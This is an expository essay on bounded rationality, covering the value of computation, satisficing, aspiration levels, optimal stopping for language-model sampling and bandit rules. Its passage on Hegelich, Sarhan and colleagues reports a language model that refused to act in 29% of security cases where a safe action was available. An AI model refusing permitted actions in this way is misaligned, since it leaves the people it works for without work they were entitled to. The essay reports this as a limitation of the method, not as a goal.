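A chess player can see every legal move, but working out how good each one is takes much more work. In 1968 Matheson and the statistician I. J. Good independently proposed choosing computations by how much they are expected to improve the decision, as Hay, Russell and colleagues (2012) recount in *Selecting Computations*. Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald developed the idea into a theory of how a program should control its own reasoning, and applied it to Othello.

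*Learning to select computations* (2017) defines the value of a computation as the expected improvement in the final choice if the agent performs that computation and then continues optimally, minus the cost of all the computing involved. The agent performs the computation with the highest value, and acts when none has a positive value.

The condition "continues in the best way" is difficult to evaluate because the agent must also consider every later computation. *Improving Human Decision-Making by Discovering Efficient Strategies for Hierarchical Planning* (2021) notes that the exact value is generally intractable. A common approximation assumes that the agent will act immediately after the next computation. This assumption was enough for drawing offers, but it can make a reasoning agent stop too soon.

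Suppose an agent has two options in a model that Hay and colleagues use. One yields 0.7 for certain. The other yields 1 if it succeeds and 0 if it fails, and every success rate from 0 to 1 is equally likely. The agent can simulate the second option, and each simulation subtracts 0.001 from the agent's payoff. After s successes in n simulations, the agent's estimate of the success rate is (s + 1)/(n + 2).

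Before any simulation the estimate is 1/2, so the agent favours the certain 0.7. One success would raise the estimate to 2/3, and one failure would lower it to 1/3. Both are below 0.7, so an agent that looks one step ahead sees no benefit in simulating and takes the 0.7.

But two successes in a row would raise the estimate to 3/4, and the agent would switch. This happens with probability 1/3 and improves the expected payoff by 0.05, for an average gain of about 0.017. The agent runs the second simulation only if the first succeeds, so the plan costs 0.0015 on average. Its net expected payoff is about 0.715, and a longer plan can do better.

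Hay and colleagues prove that the one-step rule may stop too early but never too late, because whenever it selects another computation, the optimal policy does too. *Metareasoning for Planning Under Uncertainty* (2015) accepts this weakness in order to decide quickly between thinking and acting. A less drastic shortcut compares one option at a time with its best rival, but allows for several computations about that option.

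For the agent with the certain 0.7, the optimal policy never uses more than 207 simulations. Other problems have no such limit. Suppose the certain option pays 0.5 and the other has a success rate of either 1/3 or 2/3, with equal probability. Learning which rate is correct would be worth 1/12 to the agent. The agent's beliefs depend only on the number of successes minus the number of failures, so a success followed by a failure returns them to what they were before. If simulating was worthwhile at that point, it is worthwhile again now, however many simulations the agent has already run.

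An optimal agent can therefore spend more on a decision than the decision could be worth. It can't do so on average, because the expected number of simulations is at most 1/12 divided by the cost of one simulation. Successes and failures could in principle alternate forever, but the probability of this is zero.

Another of Hay and colleagues' examples shows why Pandora's ranking fails here. One option is worth 1.5 or −1.5, and another is worth 1.75 or 0.25, with both values equally likely in each case. Finding out the value of either option costs 0.2. A third option, the fallback, has a known value. If the fallback is worth −2, the agent should examine the first option before the second, for an expected payoff of 1.05 against 1.01. If it is worth 0.9, the agent should start with the second, for 1.18 against 1.11, because a good fallback makes it more useful to learn that the second option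 is bad. Pandora's rule can't produce this change in order, since under it a fallback can affect only when she stops.

Developers have also used the value of computation to train language models. In *Monitor-Generate-Verify (MGV)*, Oh and Gobet (2025) describe a method by De Sabbata and colleagues that rewards a model for its written reasoning. The reward is the increase in the logarithm of the probability of the correct answer, minus a penalty for each token (a word or piece of a word). With a penalty of 0.001 per token, raising the probability from 0.2 to 0.8 justifies up to 1,386 tokens, while raising it from 0.8 to 0.9 justifies only 117. Models trained this way wrote shorter reasoning for easier problems.

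Some researchers call this kind of rule satisficing. *Mechanism-Based Intelligence* (Grassi, 2026) proposes a design for systems of many AI agents in which each agent stops searching when the marginal gain no longer exceeds the marginal cost of computing. The paper presents this rule as an application of Simon's idea, but the agent is still maximising a payoff that includes the cost of computing.

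### Information as a cost

To calculate the value of a computation, an agent needs a list of the computations it could perform and the price of each. Ortega and Braun (2012), in *Thermodynamics as a theory of decision-making with information processing costs*, use a more abstract cost. The agent starts with a default distribution p₀, which gives the probability of its choosing each option x without deliberating. Deliberation changes these probabilities to p, and the cost depends on how far p is from p₀. The agent chooses p to maximise

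Σ p(x)U(x) − (1/β) Σ p(x) log(p(x)/p₀(x))

where U(x) is the payoff of option x. The first sum is the expected payoff. The second is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two distributions. It is zero if the agent sticks to its default and grows as the agent becomes more selective. The solution is

p(x) = p₀(x)e^(βU(x))/Z

where Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. The parameter β sets how cheap deliberation is. At β = 0 the agent follows its default, and as β grows without limit it becomes a perfect maximiser. With three options that are equally likely by default, the rule gives these probabilities:

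| β | Option worth 1 | Option worth 0.8 | Option worth 0 | Expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% | 0.60 |
| 1 | 45.7% | 37.4% | 16.8% | 0.76 |
| 5 | 72.7% | 26.8% | 0.5% | 0.94 |
| 20 | 98.2% | 1.8% | 0.0% | 1.00 |

At β = 5 the agent almost never takes the worthless option but often takes the second best, because avoiding large mistakes requires less deliberation than avoiding small ones.

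The agent's choice depends on the default p₀ as well as on β. If p₀ gives an option zero probability, the agent will never choose it, however good the option is and however large β becomes. The default therefore plays the same role as Simon's considered set, but it can also represent options the agent is unlikely to think of, by giving them a low probability.

*Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality* (Ortega, Braun and colleagues, 2015) describes a search procedure that produces such choices. The agent draws an option at random from its default distribution and accepts it with a probability that rises with its payoff. If it rejects the option, it draws again. To reproduce the rule above, the acceptance probability should be e^(β(U − U\*)), where U\* is the highest possible payoff. At β = 5, the agent in the table always accepts the best option when it draws it, accepts the second best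 37% of the time, and needs about 2.2 draws on average. The length of the search depends on how common good options are, not on the total number of options.

Ortega and colleagues call this satisficing and call U\* an aspiration level. But U\* is normally the best possible payoff, and the agent accepts less only by chance, so this is quite different from Simon's idea of a standard that an option either meets or doesn't.

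The logarithm follows from three assumptions about cost. The cost of narrowing the options to a target depends only on the target's probability, it is higher for less probable targets, and the costs of successive steps add up. A random search for a target with probability q takes 1/q draws on average, so this cost grows with the logarithm of the expected number of draws. Going from 10 expected draws to 100 adds the same cost as going from 1 to 10. In the running example it adds ten times as much, because every draw has the same cost. The information cost seems better suited to an agent that can rule out large groups of options at once than to one that must examine them one at a time.

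### Games in which strategies have costs

Computation costs have stranger effects when agents play against each other. In the machine games of *Algorithmic Rationality* (Halpern and Pass, 2014), each player chooses a program to play for it. A player's payoff depends on the programs' moves and on their complexity. Complexity can mean running time, memory or program length, and it can vary with the input. In Rubinstein's earlier model, complexity was only the number of states in a machine.

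Halpern and Pass begin with a one-player game in which the player sees a large odd number and must either say whether it is prime or decline to answer. A right answer earns $2, a wrong one loses $1,000, and declining earns $1. If computation is free, the player should always work out the answer. If it isn't, the player should decline once the number is so long that finding the answer costs more than the extra dollar it would earn. For a number with 100 binary digits, guessing "not prime" to save effort would lose about $27 on average, because about 3% of odd numbers of that length are prime.

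In rock-paper-scissors, a win is worth 1, a loss −1 and a draw 0. In an equilibrium, neither player can gain by changing strategy alone. The usual game has only one equilibrium, in which both players choose each move with probability 1/3. Now suppose that using a program that always plays the same move reduces a player's payoff by 1, and using a program that randomises reduces it by 2.

If both players randomise, each breaks even on the game and has 2 subtracted for computation. A player that switches to always playing rock still breaks even but has only 1 subtracted, so it gains by switching. More generally, against any opponent some fixed move does at least as well as any random mixture, and less is subtracted for it. Neither player can therefore be randomising in an equilibrium. But if both play fixed moves, at least one of them isn't winning, and it can gain by switching to the move that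 beats the other's. The game therefore has no equilibrium, however small the extra amount subtracted for randomising.

*When Can Limited Randomness Be Used in Repeated Games?* (2015) summarises the result that equilibria always exist when randomising is free. Making only the first 10,000 steps of a computation free doesn't guarantee an equilibrium. A program that tosses a fair coin a limited number of times can't choose a move with a probability of exactly 1/3, because all its probabilities are fractions whose denominator is a power of 2. It can get extremely close, and players who ignored tiny gains would then have no reason to change their strategies.

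Subtracting a cost for memory can also support cooperation. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, a player can beat the payoff from cooperating with tit-for-tat only by counting the rounds and defecting in the last one. Neyman's players couldn't count far enough, but Halpern and Pass's can, with the cost of the memory subtracted from their payoff. If later payoffs count for less, the gain from defecting in the last round of a long game is worth very little at the start. For example, if each round counts 5% less than the one before, a gain of 2 after 100 rounds is worth about 0.01. If the memory costs more than that, counting isn't worthwhile, and tit-for-tat is an equilibrium.

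The flexibility of these models is also their main weakness, because a theorist can turn almost any behaviour into an equilibrium by assigning high enough costs to every alternative. Halpern and Pass acknowledge this, and answer that people do keep to strategies they know aren't the best because switching is a burden. That is plausible, but a cost explains a choice only if there is evidence for the cost besides the choice itself. The model also leaves out the cost of one difficult computation, since it assumes the players already know which program is best.

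### Sampling answers from a language model

A program can often get a better answer from a language model by querying it several times. In best-of-N sampling, the program generates a fixed number of answers, N, scores each with a reward model (a second model trained to predict which answers people prefer), and returns the highest-scoring one.

Fixing the number of draws, N, in advance is wasteful when each draw has a cost. In the running example with c = 0.02, the best fixed number is six, which gives an average net payoff of 0.737. Stopping at the first offer of at least 0.8 raises that average to 0.8. The agent with the fixed plan makes all six draws even if the first offer is 0.95.

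Kalayci, Raman and Dughmi (2025), in *Optimal Stopping vs Best-Of-N for Inference Time Optimization*, treat each answer as one of Pandora's boxes. The boxes are all alike, but the program doesn't know how the scores are distributed, and the distribution varies greatly from prompt to prompt. It therefore has to estimate the reservation value as it goes:

1. Generate a minimum number of answers and score them.
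2. Estimate how the highest scores are distributed, and use this to calculate an upper confidence bound on the reservation value, a figure that the true value is unlikely to exceed.
3. Stop if the best answer so far reaches the bound. Otherwise generate another answer and return to step 2.

Using an upper bound makes the program more likely to continue when it has little evidence. As answers accumulate, the bound moves closer to the true reservation value.

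Kalayci and colleagues compare this method with an ideal agent that knows the distribution from the start. No method can guarantee a small shortfall for every distribution, so theirs must be given the family the distribution belongs to. For exponential distributions, in which high scores become steadily rarer, they prove that if the confidence bounds hold, the expected shortfall is at most the average score times a factor that depends on the confidence level but not on the cost of an answer.

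This guarantee is most useful when the deduction for each answer is small. If the average score is 1 and each answer deducts 0.01, the ideal agent nets about 4.6, so losing even 1 would be serious. If each answer deducts one millionth, the agent nets about 13.8, and the same loss would matter less.

The practical version departs from the theorem because real scores need not follow the assumed distribution. It also converts scores into payoffs that are comparable across prompts, using the estimated 99th percentile of scores for each prompt as the benchmark. The payoff is capped at 1 for answers at or above the benchmark, and falls to 0.54 one point below it and 0.24 two points below.

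Kalayci and colleagues tested the method on 200 prompts with four language models of 7 to 9 billion parameters and two reward models. They generated 960 answers for each combination and replayed them in 100 random orders. With costs between 0.0002 and 0.002 per answer, the method matched or beat the best fixed N in nearly all cases, without needing that N as an input. With the same average number of answers, the adaptive method found the higher-scoring answer more than 54% of the time at most of the cost levels, counting ties as half, a modest advantage over the 50% expected if the methods were equal.

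The largest reduction in the number of answers came from a variant that doesn't use costs. The user sets a target payoff, such as 0.9, and the program stops when its best answer appears to reach it. For targets of 0.75 and above, it needed 15–35% fewer answers than a fixed N of the same average quality, and the reduction was largest at the highest targets. The variant is a satisficer whose aspiration level adjusts to what the model can achieve on each prompt.

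These savings are in the number of answers generated, and only reward models were used to measure quality. Best-of-N can generate all its answers at the same time, whereas a program that decides after each answer whether to continue has to wait for that answer, so it may take longer to reply even if it does less computing.

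## Setting and adjusting the threshold without solving a harder problem

When each draw in the running example costs 0.02, the best aspiration level is the reservation value, 0.8, which gives an average net payoff of 0.8. An agent that guesses 0.7 averages 0.783, so working out the right level is worth about 0.017. If the calculation costs 0.03, the agent should guess. But the agent can't find out that the calculation is worth only 0.017 without doing the calculation or making a quicker estimate, which also has a cost.

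### The regress argument

The difficulty is general, and it has four premises:

1. A limited agent has to think in order to choose well, and thinking has a cost.
2. A rational agent takes every cost into account, so before it thinks it should weigh the cost of thinking against the expected improvement in its choice.
3. Weighing these is more thinking.
4. That thinking has a cost as well, which the agent should also weigh before paying it.

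The last two steps repeat without end. An agent that must weigh every cost before it acts will never act.

*Two Paradoxes of Bounded Rationality* (Thorstad, 2022) gives the example of a person deciding how much to save for retirement this year. At the lowest level, the options are amounts of money. The next level adds ways of deciding on an amount, such as copying a colleague or building a spreadsheet. The level above that adds ways of choosing between the colleague and the spreadsheet, and so on. Each level improves on the one below for the same reason, so there is no obvious place to stop.

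The second premise comes naturally to economists. In *Why Bounded Rationality?*, Conlisk (1996) argues for including deliberation in economic models because "good economics requires that we entertain all costs". He is also the economist most associated with the regress this creates. According to *Cognitive Economics*, an overview of research on limited thinking, deciding how long to think is almost always strictly harder than the original decision. The overview suggests that far more economic models would include decision costs if not for this problem.

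The regress would arise even if the higher levels were easier. If each level took half as much computation as the one below, the total would be finite, but the agent would still have infinitely many steps to complete. If each level takes more computation than the last, as Thorstad thinks likely, the agent doesn't have enough to go far.

No agent can optimise at every level, but an agent may lose little by stopping early. In the running example, any aspiration level between 0.6 and 0.9 gives an average of at least 0.75. An agent that picks a level in this range loses at most 0.05, so thinking more about how to pick the level can't recover more than that. But the agent has to know the range, perhaps from earlier searches.

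Reinhard Selten, an economist who developed Simon's ideas, rejected the second premise. For him, a boundedly rational agent adapts without optimising at any level. He distinguished this from optimisation under constraints, in which the agent still maximises but must also account for the time and effort that thinking takes. He argued that an agent that couldn't solve the original problem is unlikely to solve this more complicated one. In Selten's usage, Weitzman's Pandora isn't boundedly rational, because she finds the best policy given her search costs.

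### Letting a designer do the optimising

Russell and Subramanian, in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, keep the optimising but take it away from the agent. They define an agent as bounded-optimal if it runs the best program that its machine can run in its environment. In symbols, the program is

l\* = argmax V(l, M, E), taken over all programs l that machine M can run,

where V is the expected payoff from running l on M in the environments E. The time that a program takes to reach a decision affects what happens in the environment, so V already includes the cost of delay. A chess program that finds the perfect move after its clock has run out scores badly.

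Their example is a machine that sorts letters by reading the postcodes. Imagine one with two reading procedures. The fast procedure takes 1 second and is right 40% of the time, while the slow one takes 4 seconds and is right 70% of the time. A correctly sorted letter is worth 1. If a deadline arrives, the machine uses the best answer it has. The expected payoff per letter depends on the program and on how time matters:

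| Situation | Fast only | Slow only | Fast, then slow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deadline at 3 seconds | 0.40 | 0 | 0.40 |
| Each second costs 0.05 | 0.35 | 0.50 | 0.45 |
| Each second costs 0.12 | 0.28 | 0.22 | 0.10 |
| Deadline equally likely at any time within 10 seconds | 0.36 | 0.42 | 0.51 |

An agent needs only one procedure when it knows the deadline or when each second of delay lowers the value of its answer by a fixed amount. If the deadline is unpredictable, it can do better by getting a rough answer first. Russell and Subramanian simulated a letter sorter that could choose from 40 neural networks with different running times. At the best sorting speed, about six letters a minute, the optimal sequence of networks did about 7% better than the best single network on the same hardware.

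The sorter avoids the regress because it runs the program it was given without weighing whether more computation is worthwhile. But its designer had to choose that program, and a computer with 8 megabytes of memory can hold any one of 2^(2²⁶) different programs. Russell and Subramanian find the best sequence efficiently only because their machine is very simple and its designer knows both how good each procedure is and when deadlines tend to fall. They don't include the effort of designing the program in V.

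Unlike the agent, the designer usually has no letter waiting and can use one design for many decisions. If finding the best sequence uses resources worth 1,000 sorted letters and raises the payoff from 0.42 to 0.51 per letter, the gain makes up for the search after about 11,000 letters. But the designer doesn't know beforehand how large the improvement will be, so the regress starts again with the designer, though with less at stake in each decision. A best program exists, because a finite machine can run only finitely many programs, but bounded optimality works better as a standard for judging programs than as a method for finding them.

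Russell and Subramanian also propose a looser standard, under which a program counts as good enough if, on a machine faster by some fixed factor, it would match any other program running on the original machine. One program can meet this standard for many deadlines and time penalties by running procedures suited to longer and longer deadlines in turn. If there is a time penalty but no deadline, the program can't tell when to stop, so the designer gives it an aspiration level equal to the quality of the answer that the best program for that penalty would act on. The designer calculates this level, and the agent only has to search until an answer reaches it. In the table, the level is 0.7 when the penalty is 0.05 per second and 0.4 when it is 0.12.

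### Looking for a fixed point

In *How to Decide How to Decide How to...* (1991), Barton Lipman examines the hierarchy of decisions about how to decide. Each added level gives the agent new options, such as thinking about which method to use. Lipman asks whether the hierarchy has a fixed point, which is a description of the problem so complete that another level would add nothing new. If it does, the best option is well defined, even counting all the time and computation used in thinking, and the agent should take it.

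Thorstad explains that models of this kind typically need uncountably many levels to reach the limit, more than an agent could work through even in an infinite sequence of steps. In later work, Philippe Mongin looks for something more modest, a level beyond which further thinking always leads to the same action. If every analysis from the third level up ends with the person saving $5,000, the person can save that amount and ignore the higher levels.

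These results answer the charge that rational choice is incoherent when thinking takes time and resources, but they give little help to an agent that has to set an aspiration level. The agent can know that a fixed point exists without knowing what to do there, and finding out would require solving a far larger problem than the one it started with. Thorstad objects that people facing ordinary decisions are not responding to such limits at all.

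### Rules that need no calculation

An agent that follows the rule "take the first offer of at least 0.7" only compares each offer with a number. Because it doesn't weigh any costs, it avoids the regress.

Someone still has to explain why the number is 0.7. If the agent chose its rule by comparing the costs and benefits of different rules, it faces the regress again, and Rich and colleagues' result suggests that this comparison can be very hard. But the agent may instead have copied the rule, learned it from a teacher or formed it by habit. These origins explain how the regress ends, but they don't show that the rule is a good one. To find that out, the agent or an observer has to look at how well the rule performs.

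Some rules require a little calculation. Artinger and colleagues describe an experiment by Gabaix and others in which people chose among eight options with nine attributes each, uncovering the attributes as they searched. Computing the best order of search was intractable. People's choices fitted a rule that compares stopping now with stopping after one more look. Programs use the same short-sighted approximation to estimate the value of computation. Such a rule ends the regress after one level, but this leads to some errors.

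### Known risks and ill-defined problems

How well a simple rule performs depends partly on what the agent can know about the problem. Artinger and colleagues distinguish several kinds of problem. Under risk, the agent knows every option, outcome and probability, as in roulette. Under ambiguity, it knows the possible outcomes but not their probabilities, as when drawing from an urn with an unknown mix of red and black balls. Under uncertainty, it can't list everything that might happen, as in Savage's example of planning a picnic. A problem can also be fully specified but intractable, like chess.

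Under risk, an agent that can do the calculation has nothing to gain from a simpler rule. Where the agent has to estimate something from limited data, a simpler rule can win even if computation is free. The reason is a standard result in statistics:

expected squared error = bias² + variance + irreducible noise

A method's bias is how far its estimates are from the truth on average, and its variance is how much they change from one sample to another. Suppose the best aspiration level is 0.8. An agent that always uses 0.7 has a bias of −0.1 and no variance, for a squared error of 0.01. A second agent estimates the level from past offers. Its estimates are right on average, but with ten offers they have a standard deviation of 0.15, for an expected squared error of 0.0225. If the variance shrinks in inverse proportion to the number of offers, the second agent needs 23 offers to do better than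 the first.

Artinger and colleagues collect many comparisons that fit this pattern. Marketing managers often assume that customers who have bought something within a set number of days will buy again. Wübben and von Wangenheim tested this rule in three industries, expecting a statistical model to beat it, but the rule predicted purchases as well as the model or better. In investment, DeMiguel and colleagues found that no sophisticated method using ten years of data consistently beat splitting money equally among the assets. With 25 assets, the standard method would need about 250 years of data to outperform the equal split.

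These results support simplicity more clearly than satisficing. An equal split involves no search and no aspiration level, as Artinger and colleagues acknowledge. Most of the tests also concern predictions, where there is a right answer. The survey notes that few models specify how agents form their aspiration levels. The advantage depends on scarce data, and in a comparison across 63 datasets it disappeared as the samples grew.

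Uncertainty does not guarantee that a satisficer will do well, either. In a simulated market described in the survey, Witt had firms that maximised expected profit compete with firms that satisficed and firms that repeated what had worked. Which type survived depended heavily on the starting conditions. Artinger and colleagues therefore claim only that no class of strategy is best in general when a problem is ill-defined or intractable. Finding the best rule for a particular problem requires testing the candidates on data not used to fit any of them.

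### Raising and lowering the level

An agent can start with an imperfect aspiration level and adjust it later. Simon suggested that the level rises when the agent finds satisfactory options easily and falls when it has trouble finding them. Raising the level reduces the number of options that qualify, and lowering it ensures that some option eventually will.

A very simple version works surprisingly well in the running example. Over a long series of searches, the agent raises its level by 0.004 whenever an offer meets it and lowers it by 0.001 whenever an offer falls short. At a level of α, an offer succeeds with probability 1 − α, so on average the level stays put when

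0.004 × (1 − α) = 0.001 × α

which gives α = 0.8. Above 0.8, failures push the level down, and below it, successes push it up. The agent ends up close to the best level for a cost of 0.02 without knowing how the offers are distributed.

If the offers fall between 0 and 0.7, the same rule lowers the level to about 0.56. The best level is 0.533, but the average net payoff is only about 0.003 lower at 0.56. The rule handles a change in cost much less well. If a draw costs 0.08 instead of 0.02, the best level is 0.6, but the agent stays near 0.8 and earns 0.1 less per search than it would at the best level. The ratio of the two steps determines how choosy the agent is, and the rule doesn't adjust that ratio to the cost.

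An agent can also set its threshold by looking at some options before it starts choosing. In the secretary problem, an employer sees candidates in random order, can't go back to one already rejected, and wants the best one. The best simple rule is to reject the first 37% of candidates and then take the first who beats all of them. With 100 candidates, this finds the best one about 37% of the time. The employer needs to know how many candidates there are, but nothing about how good they are likely to be.

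Adjustment can become unstable when several agents affect one another's results. *Modeling Managerial Search Behavior based on Simon's Concept of Satisficing* (Wall, 2021) simulated organisations in which managers searched for improvements and changed their aspirations in response to success and failure. As their decisions became more interdependent, managers searched more intensely and their aspiration levels swung up and down, sometimes falling below zero, at which point they would accept a change that made performance worse. In more common models, managers accept only improvements, which avoids the swings but can leave them stuck with a mediocre arrangement.

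The used-car dealers mentioned earlier are a real example of downward adjustment. Artinger and Gigerenzer studied 628 dealers, and nearly all of them followed a rule with three settings: the starting price, the time before a cut and the size of the cut. A dealer might ask €10,000 and take off 3% every 30 days, so that the price is €9,700 after one month and €9,409 after two. If an identical car arrives two months after the first, it is listed at €10,000 while the first is listed at €9,409. Artinger and Gigerenzer found such "cheap twins" on dealers' forecourts, along with high starting prices that stay fixed for a time and then drop.

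Dealers varied the settings with local conditions. They cut the price sooner where the population was denser and there were more competitors, presumably because a car that goes unsold there is more likely to be overpriced. A standard equilibrium model matched the average price and the spread of prices across the market, but not how each dealer changed a price over time. The link with local conditions suggests that the dealers' rules are well adapted, but showing that they are the best available would require comparing profits under different rules.

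### Aspirations tied to other firms' profits

An aspiration level can also depend on what others achieve. Huw Dixon's *Keeping Up with the Joneses* (2000) models many separate markets with two firms in each. A firm keeps its strategy if it earns at least the average profit across all the markets, and tries another if it earns less. The markets drift towards collusion even though no firm intends to collude.

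The prisoner's dilemma from earlier shows how this works. Let cooperating mean keeping prices high and defecting mean undercutting.

- If both cooperate, each earns 3. The average across all markets can't exceed 3, so both are satisfied and neither changes.
- If one defects, it earns 4, while the cooperator earns 0 and is dissatisfied. The cooperator may start defecting too.
- If both defect, each earns 1. As long as some markets do better, both are dissatisfied, and sooner or later they will switch to cooperating at the same time.

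Once a market enters the cooperative state, it stays there. If each firm starts with either strategy at random, and dissatisfied firms switch half the time, the share of cooperative markets rises from 25% to about 76% after ten rounds and 92% after twenty. At their customers' expense, the firms earn more than they would if each maximised its own profit in every round.

The outcome depends on what firms compare themselves with. If all firms began by defecting, the average would be 1, every firm would be satisfied, and nothing would change. Real firms don't always compare themselves with others. A study of news magazines described by Artinger and colleagues found that publishers mainly set their aspirations by their own past performance, and paid more attention to competitors when close to bankruptcy.

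### Several goals at once

In Simon's example of two jobs that differ in salary, climate and prestige, an agent that finds neither job good enough in every respect has to decide which requirement to relax. Selten and Heinz Sauermann proposed a method in 1962 that avoids putting the goals on a common scale. The agent has a separate aspiration level for each goal and changes only one of these levels at a time, in fixed steps. It tries to raise the level of the most urgent goal first. When no option meets all the levels, it lowers the level of another goal, called the retreat variable.

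For example, a person has three job offers:

| Job | Salary | Days at home each week |
|---|---|---|
| A | £40,000 | 3 |
| B | £50,000 | 1 |
| C | £45,000 | 2 |

The person starts by asking for £45,000 and three days at home, which no job offers. If the person lowers the requirement for days at home to two, job C qualifies. The person then tries to raise the salary requirement to £50,000, finds that no job offers that with two days at home, and takes C. If the person instead lowers the salary requirement to £40,000, they take job A. The person never has to say how much money a day at home is worth. But the order of concessions determines which job they take, so it needs as much thought as an exchange rate would, although it may be easier to state.

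Hegelich, Sarhan and colleagues (2026), in *Resolving Multi-Goal Trade-Offs in Single-Pass Decision Models*, built Selten's method into a small language model that chooses between actions on a computer system. They added a floor for each goal, and the model takes no action if every option would breach a floor. They compared it with a model of the same size that received the priorities and floors as text in its prompt. The model with Selten's method got 83% of 352 security decisions right, against 78% for the prompted model, but did worse on a separate set of 200 cases, with 81.5% against 85.5%.

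The method's main advantage in the security tests was that it responded better to changed priorities. In 48 pairs of cases where a change of priorities should have changed the decision, the model got both versions right in 47 pairs, compared with 35 for the rival. But in a group of cases where a safe action was available, the model refused to act 29% of the time.

### Learning which option is good enough

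So far, the agent could see an option's payoff by examining it. In a bandit problem, named after slot machines, it has to learn from repeated trials. Each option, or arm, gives a payoff of 1 with some unknown probability and 0 otherwise. Performance is usually measured by regret, the expected payoff lost by not choosing the best arm every time. If the agent knows nothing about the probabilities, its regret can't stay below a fixed limit and at best grows with the logarithm of the number of trials.

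Tamatsukuri and Takahashi (2018), in *Guaranteed satisficing and finite regret*, study a satisficing rule that gives each arm the score

n × (average payoff − R)

where n is the number of times the agent has tried the arm and R is the aspiration level. The agent always picks the arm with the highest score. Suppose that arm A has paid 4 times in 10 tries and arm B once in 2 tries. At R = 0.7 both are below the level, with scores of −3 and −0.4, so the agent tries B, the arm it knows less about. At R = 0.3 both are above it, with scores of 1 and 0.4, and the agent sticks with A, which has the longer record. The same formula makes the agent explore when dissatisfied and play safe when satisfied.

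If R lies between the success rates of the best and second-best arms, regret stays below a fixed limit however long the agent continues. Suppose two arms have success rates of 0.6 and 0.4, and R is 0.5. Each try moves an arm's score up or down by 0.5. The better arm's score tends to rise over time, though it may dip at first, and its lowest point is on average two steps below zero. The worse arm's score tends to fall, and once it is below the better arm's lowest point, the agent never tries that arm again. Reaching that point takes at most 15 tries of the worse arm on average, so the expected regret can't exceed 15 × 0.2 = 3.

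Tamatsukuri and Takahashi extend the result to any number of arms, using some approximations that they check by simulation. Their agent beats the usual logarithmic limit because it starts out knowing a level that only the best arm exceeds, though not which arm that is. An animal that must find food on half its trips to survive has a natural level of 0.5, but nothing ensures that exactly one feeding ground will meet it.

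In *Neural Risk-sensitive Satisficing in Contextual Bandits*, Ito, Takahashi and Kono (2025) adapt the rule to problems where the best arm depends on the situation, using a neural network to estimate the payoffs. Their method had the lowest regret of the methods they compared on an artificial dataset and on one of space shuttle sensor readings. They set the aspiration level in advance, so the results show how well the rule can work with a suitable level but don't show whether the agent could have found one.

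A level that is too low lets the agent settle on an inferior arm. At R = 0.3, both arms in the example are good enough, and an agent that settles on the worse one loses 0.2 per try from then on.

If the level is too high, the agent never settles on one arm. At R = 0.9, each try of the better arm lowers its score by 0.3 on average, and each try of the worse arm lowers its score by 0.5. The agent always picks the arm with the higher score, so the two scores fall together, and it tries the better arm five times for every three tries of the worse. Regret therefore grows by 0.075 per try, or 75 over 1,000 tries. Regret grows much more slowly if the level is only slightly too high. At R = 0.61, the agent tries the worse arm only once in 22 tries, which adds about 0.009 regret per try.

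Shinriki, Kono and Takahashi (2026), in *Satisficing as competitive Bayesian weighting*, explain this restlessness by rewriting the rule. The agent behaves as if it estimated each arm's value as

(1 − ρ) × R + ρ × average payoff

where ρ is the arm's share of all the tries so far. The aspiration level serves as the agent's initial expectation for every arm, and an arm needs a large share of the tries to overcome it. When the agent neglects an arm, ρ shrinks and the estimate moves back towards R. With R at 0.9, an arm that has averaged 0.4 over 50 of the first 100 tries has an estimated value of 0.65. After another 100 tries of other arms, its estimate is 0.775, though the agent has learned nothing new about it. If no arm can reach R, each neglected arm eventually looks promising enough to try again.

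In simulations, adjusting the threshold in response to evidence reduced regret. The adjustment doesn't have to be precise. In the two-arm example, an agent that starts with a threshold of 0.9 can stop lowering it anywhere between 0.4 and 0.6. When the arms are closer in value, this range is narrower, but the agent also loses less each time it chooses the wrong arm.

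## Capping the payoff at a satisfactory level

If the payoff is capped at a satisfactory level, an agent that holds a good enough offer gains nothing from a better one. An agent that instead subtracts a penalty for searching from its payoff still values a better offer, and stops only because the penalty for finding one would be too large.

Let U be the payoff before capping, and A the level that counts as satisfactory. There are two common ways to apply the cap:

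- The step function gives a payoff of 1 if U is at least A, and 0 otherwise.
- The cap min(U, A) gives whichever is smaller, U or A, so the payoff rises as usual up to A and then stays flat.

If A is 0.7, an offer of 0.69 is worth nothing under the step function and 0.69 under the cap. In both cases an offer of 0.95 is worth no more than an offer of 0.7.

### Simon's two-valued payoff

Simon used the step function in his 1955 paper. A person selling a house might regard any price above $15,000 as satisfactory and any lower price as unsatisfactory. Simon remarked that a psychologist would put the boundary at the aspiration level, and an economist would put it at the price where the seller doesn't mind whether the house sells.

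The step function simplifies the search for information. The agent first identifies some satisfactory outcomes, then looks for an option that can lead only to those. Once it finds one, it knows that more information couldn't improve its choice, so it doesn't have to estimate the effort of gathering more. This avoids the regress of deciding how long to think, provided that such an option exists and the agent already has a value for A.

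Simon compared this with linear programming, a method for planning under limits such as a country's work force and steel-making capacity. Planners distinguish between finding a feasible plan, which stays within the limits, and finding the best feasible plan. Suppose a country has 100 work crews and 120 tonnes of steel. A truck takes one crew and one tonne and is worth 1, while a tank takes two crews and three tonnes and is worth 2.5. The best plan is 60 trucks and 20 tanks, worth 110. A planner who is content with 100 can add a minimum worth of 100 to the limits, find that 100 trucks satisfy them all, and stop.

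The planner doesn't have to check whether a better plan exists. But, as in the knapsack problem, a planner that can always tell quickly whether some plan meets the minimum can also find the best plan quickly. Simon thought that this test might be enough in practice if the planner could set the minimum "reasonably".

Simon also anticipated the objection that a rational seller would prefer $25,000 to $16,000, even though both prices may be very satisfactory. He replied that the step function can still be appropriate in two kinds of situation. If offers arrive one at a time and the seller must answer each before seeing the next, the seller never has to choose between the two prices. And if the seller's true payoff rises steeply up to about $15,000 and only slightly after that, the step function is a good approximation.

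Neither reply applies to a seller who already has both offers. The extra $9,000 may be worth little to that seller, but the seller gives up nothing by taking it. Philosophers disagree about whether accepting the $16,000 could still be rational.

Simon's approximation, a step from 0 to 1, can also be far from the true payoff for some offers. Li, Wang and Zhou (2025), in *Quantifying Bounded Rationality*, use computer-checked proofs to show that if a payoff function stays within a tolerance below 1/2 of such a step, only one threshold fits it, because between two thresholds the payoff would have to be within that tolerance of both 0 and 1. A payoff that rises without a jump passes through 1/2, so it can't stay that close to any step. The approximation therefore works only if few offers fall in the range where the true payoff is still rising.

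### The running example with a cap

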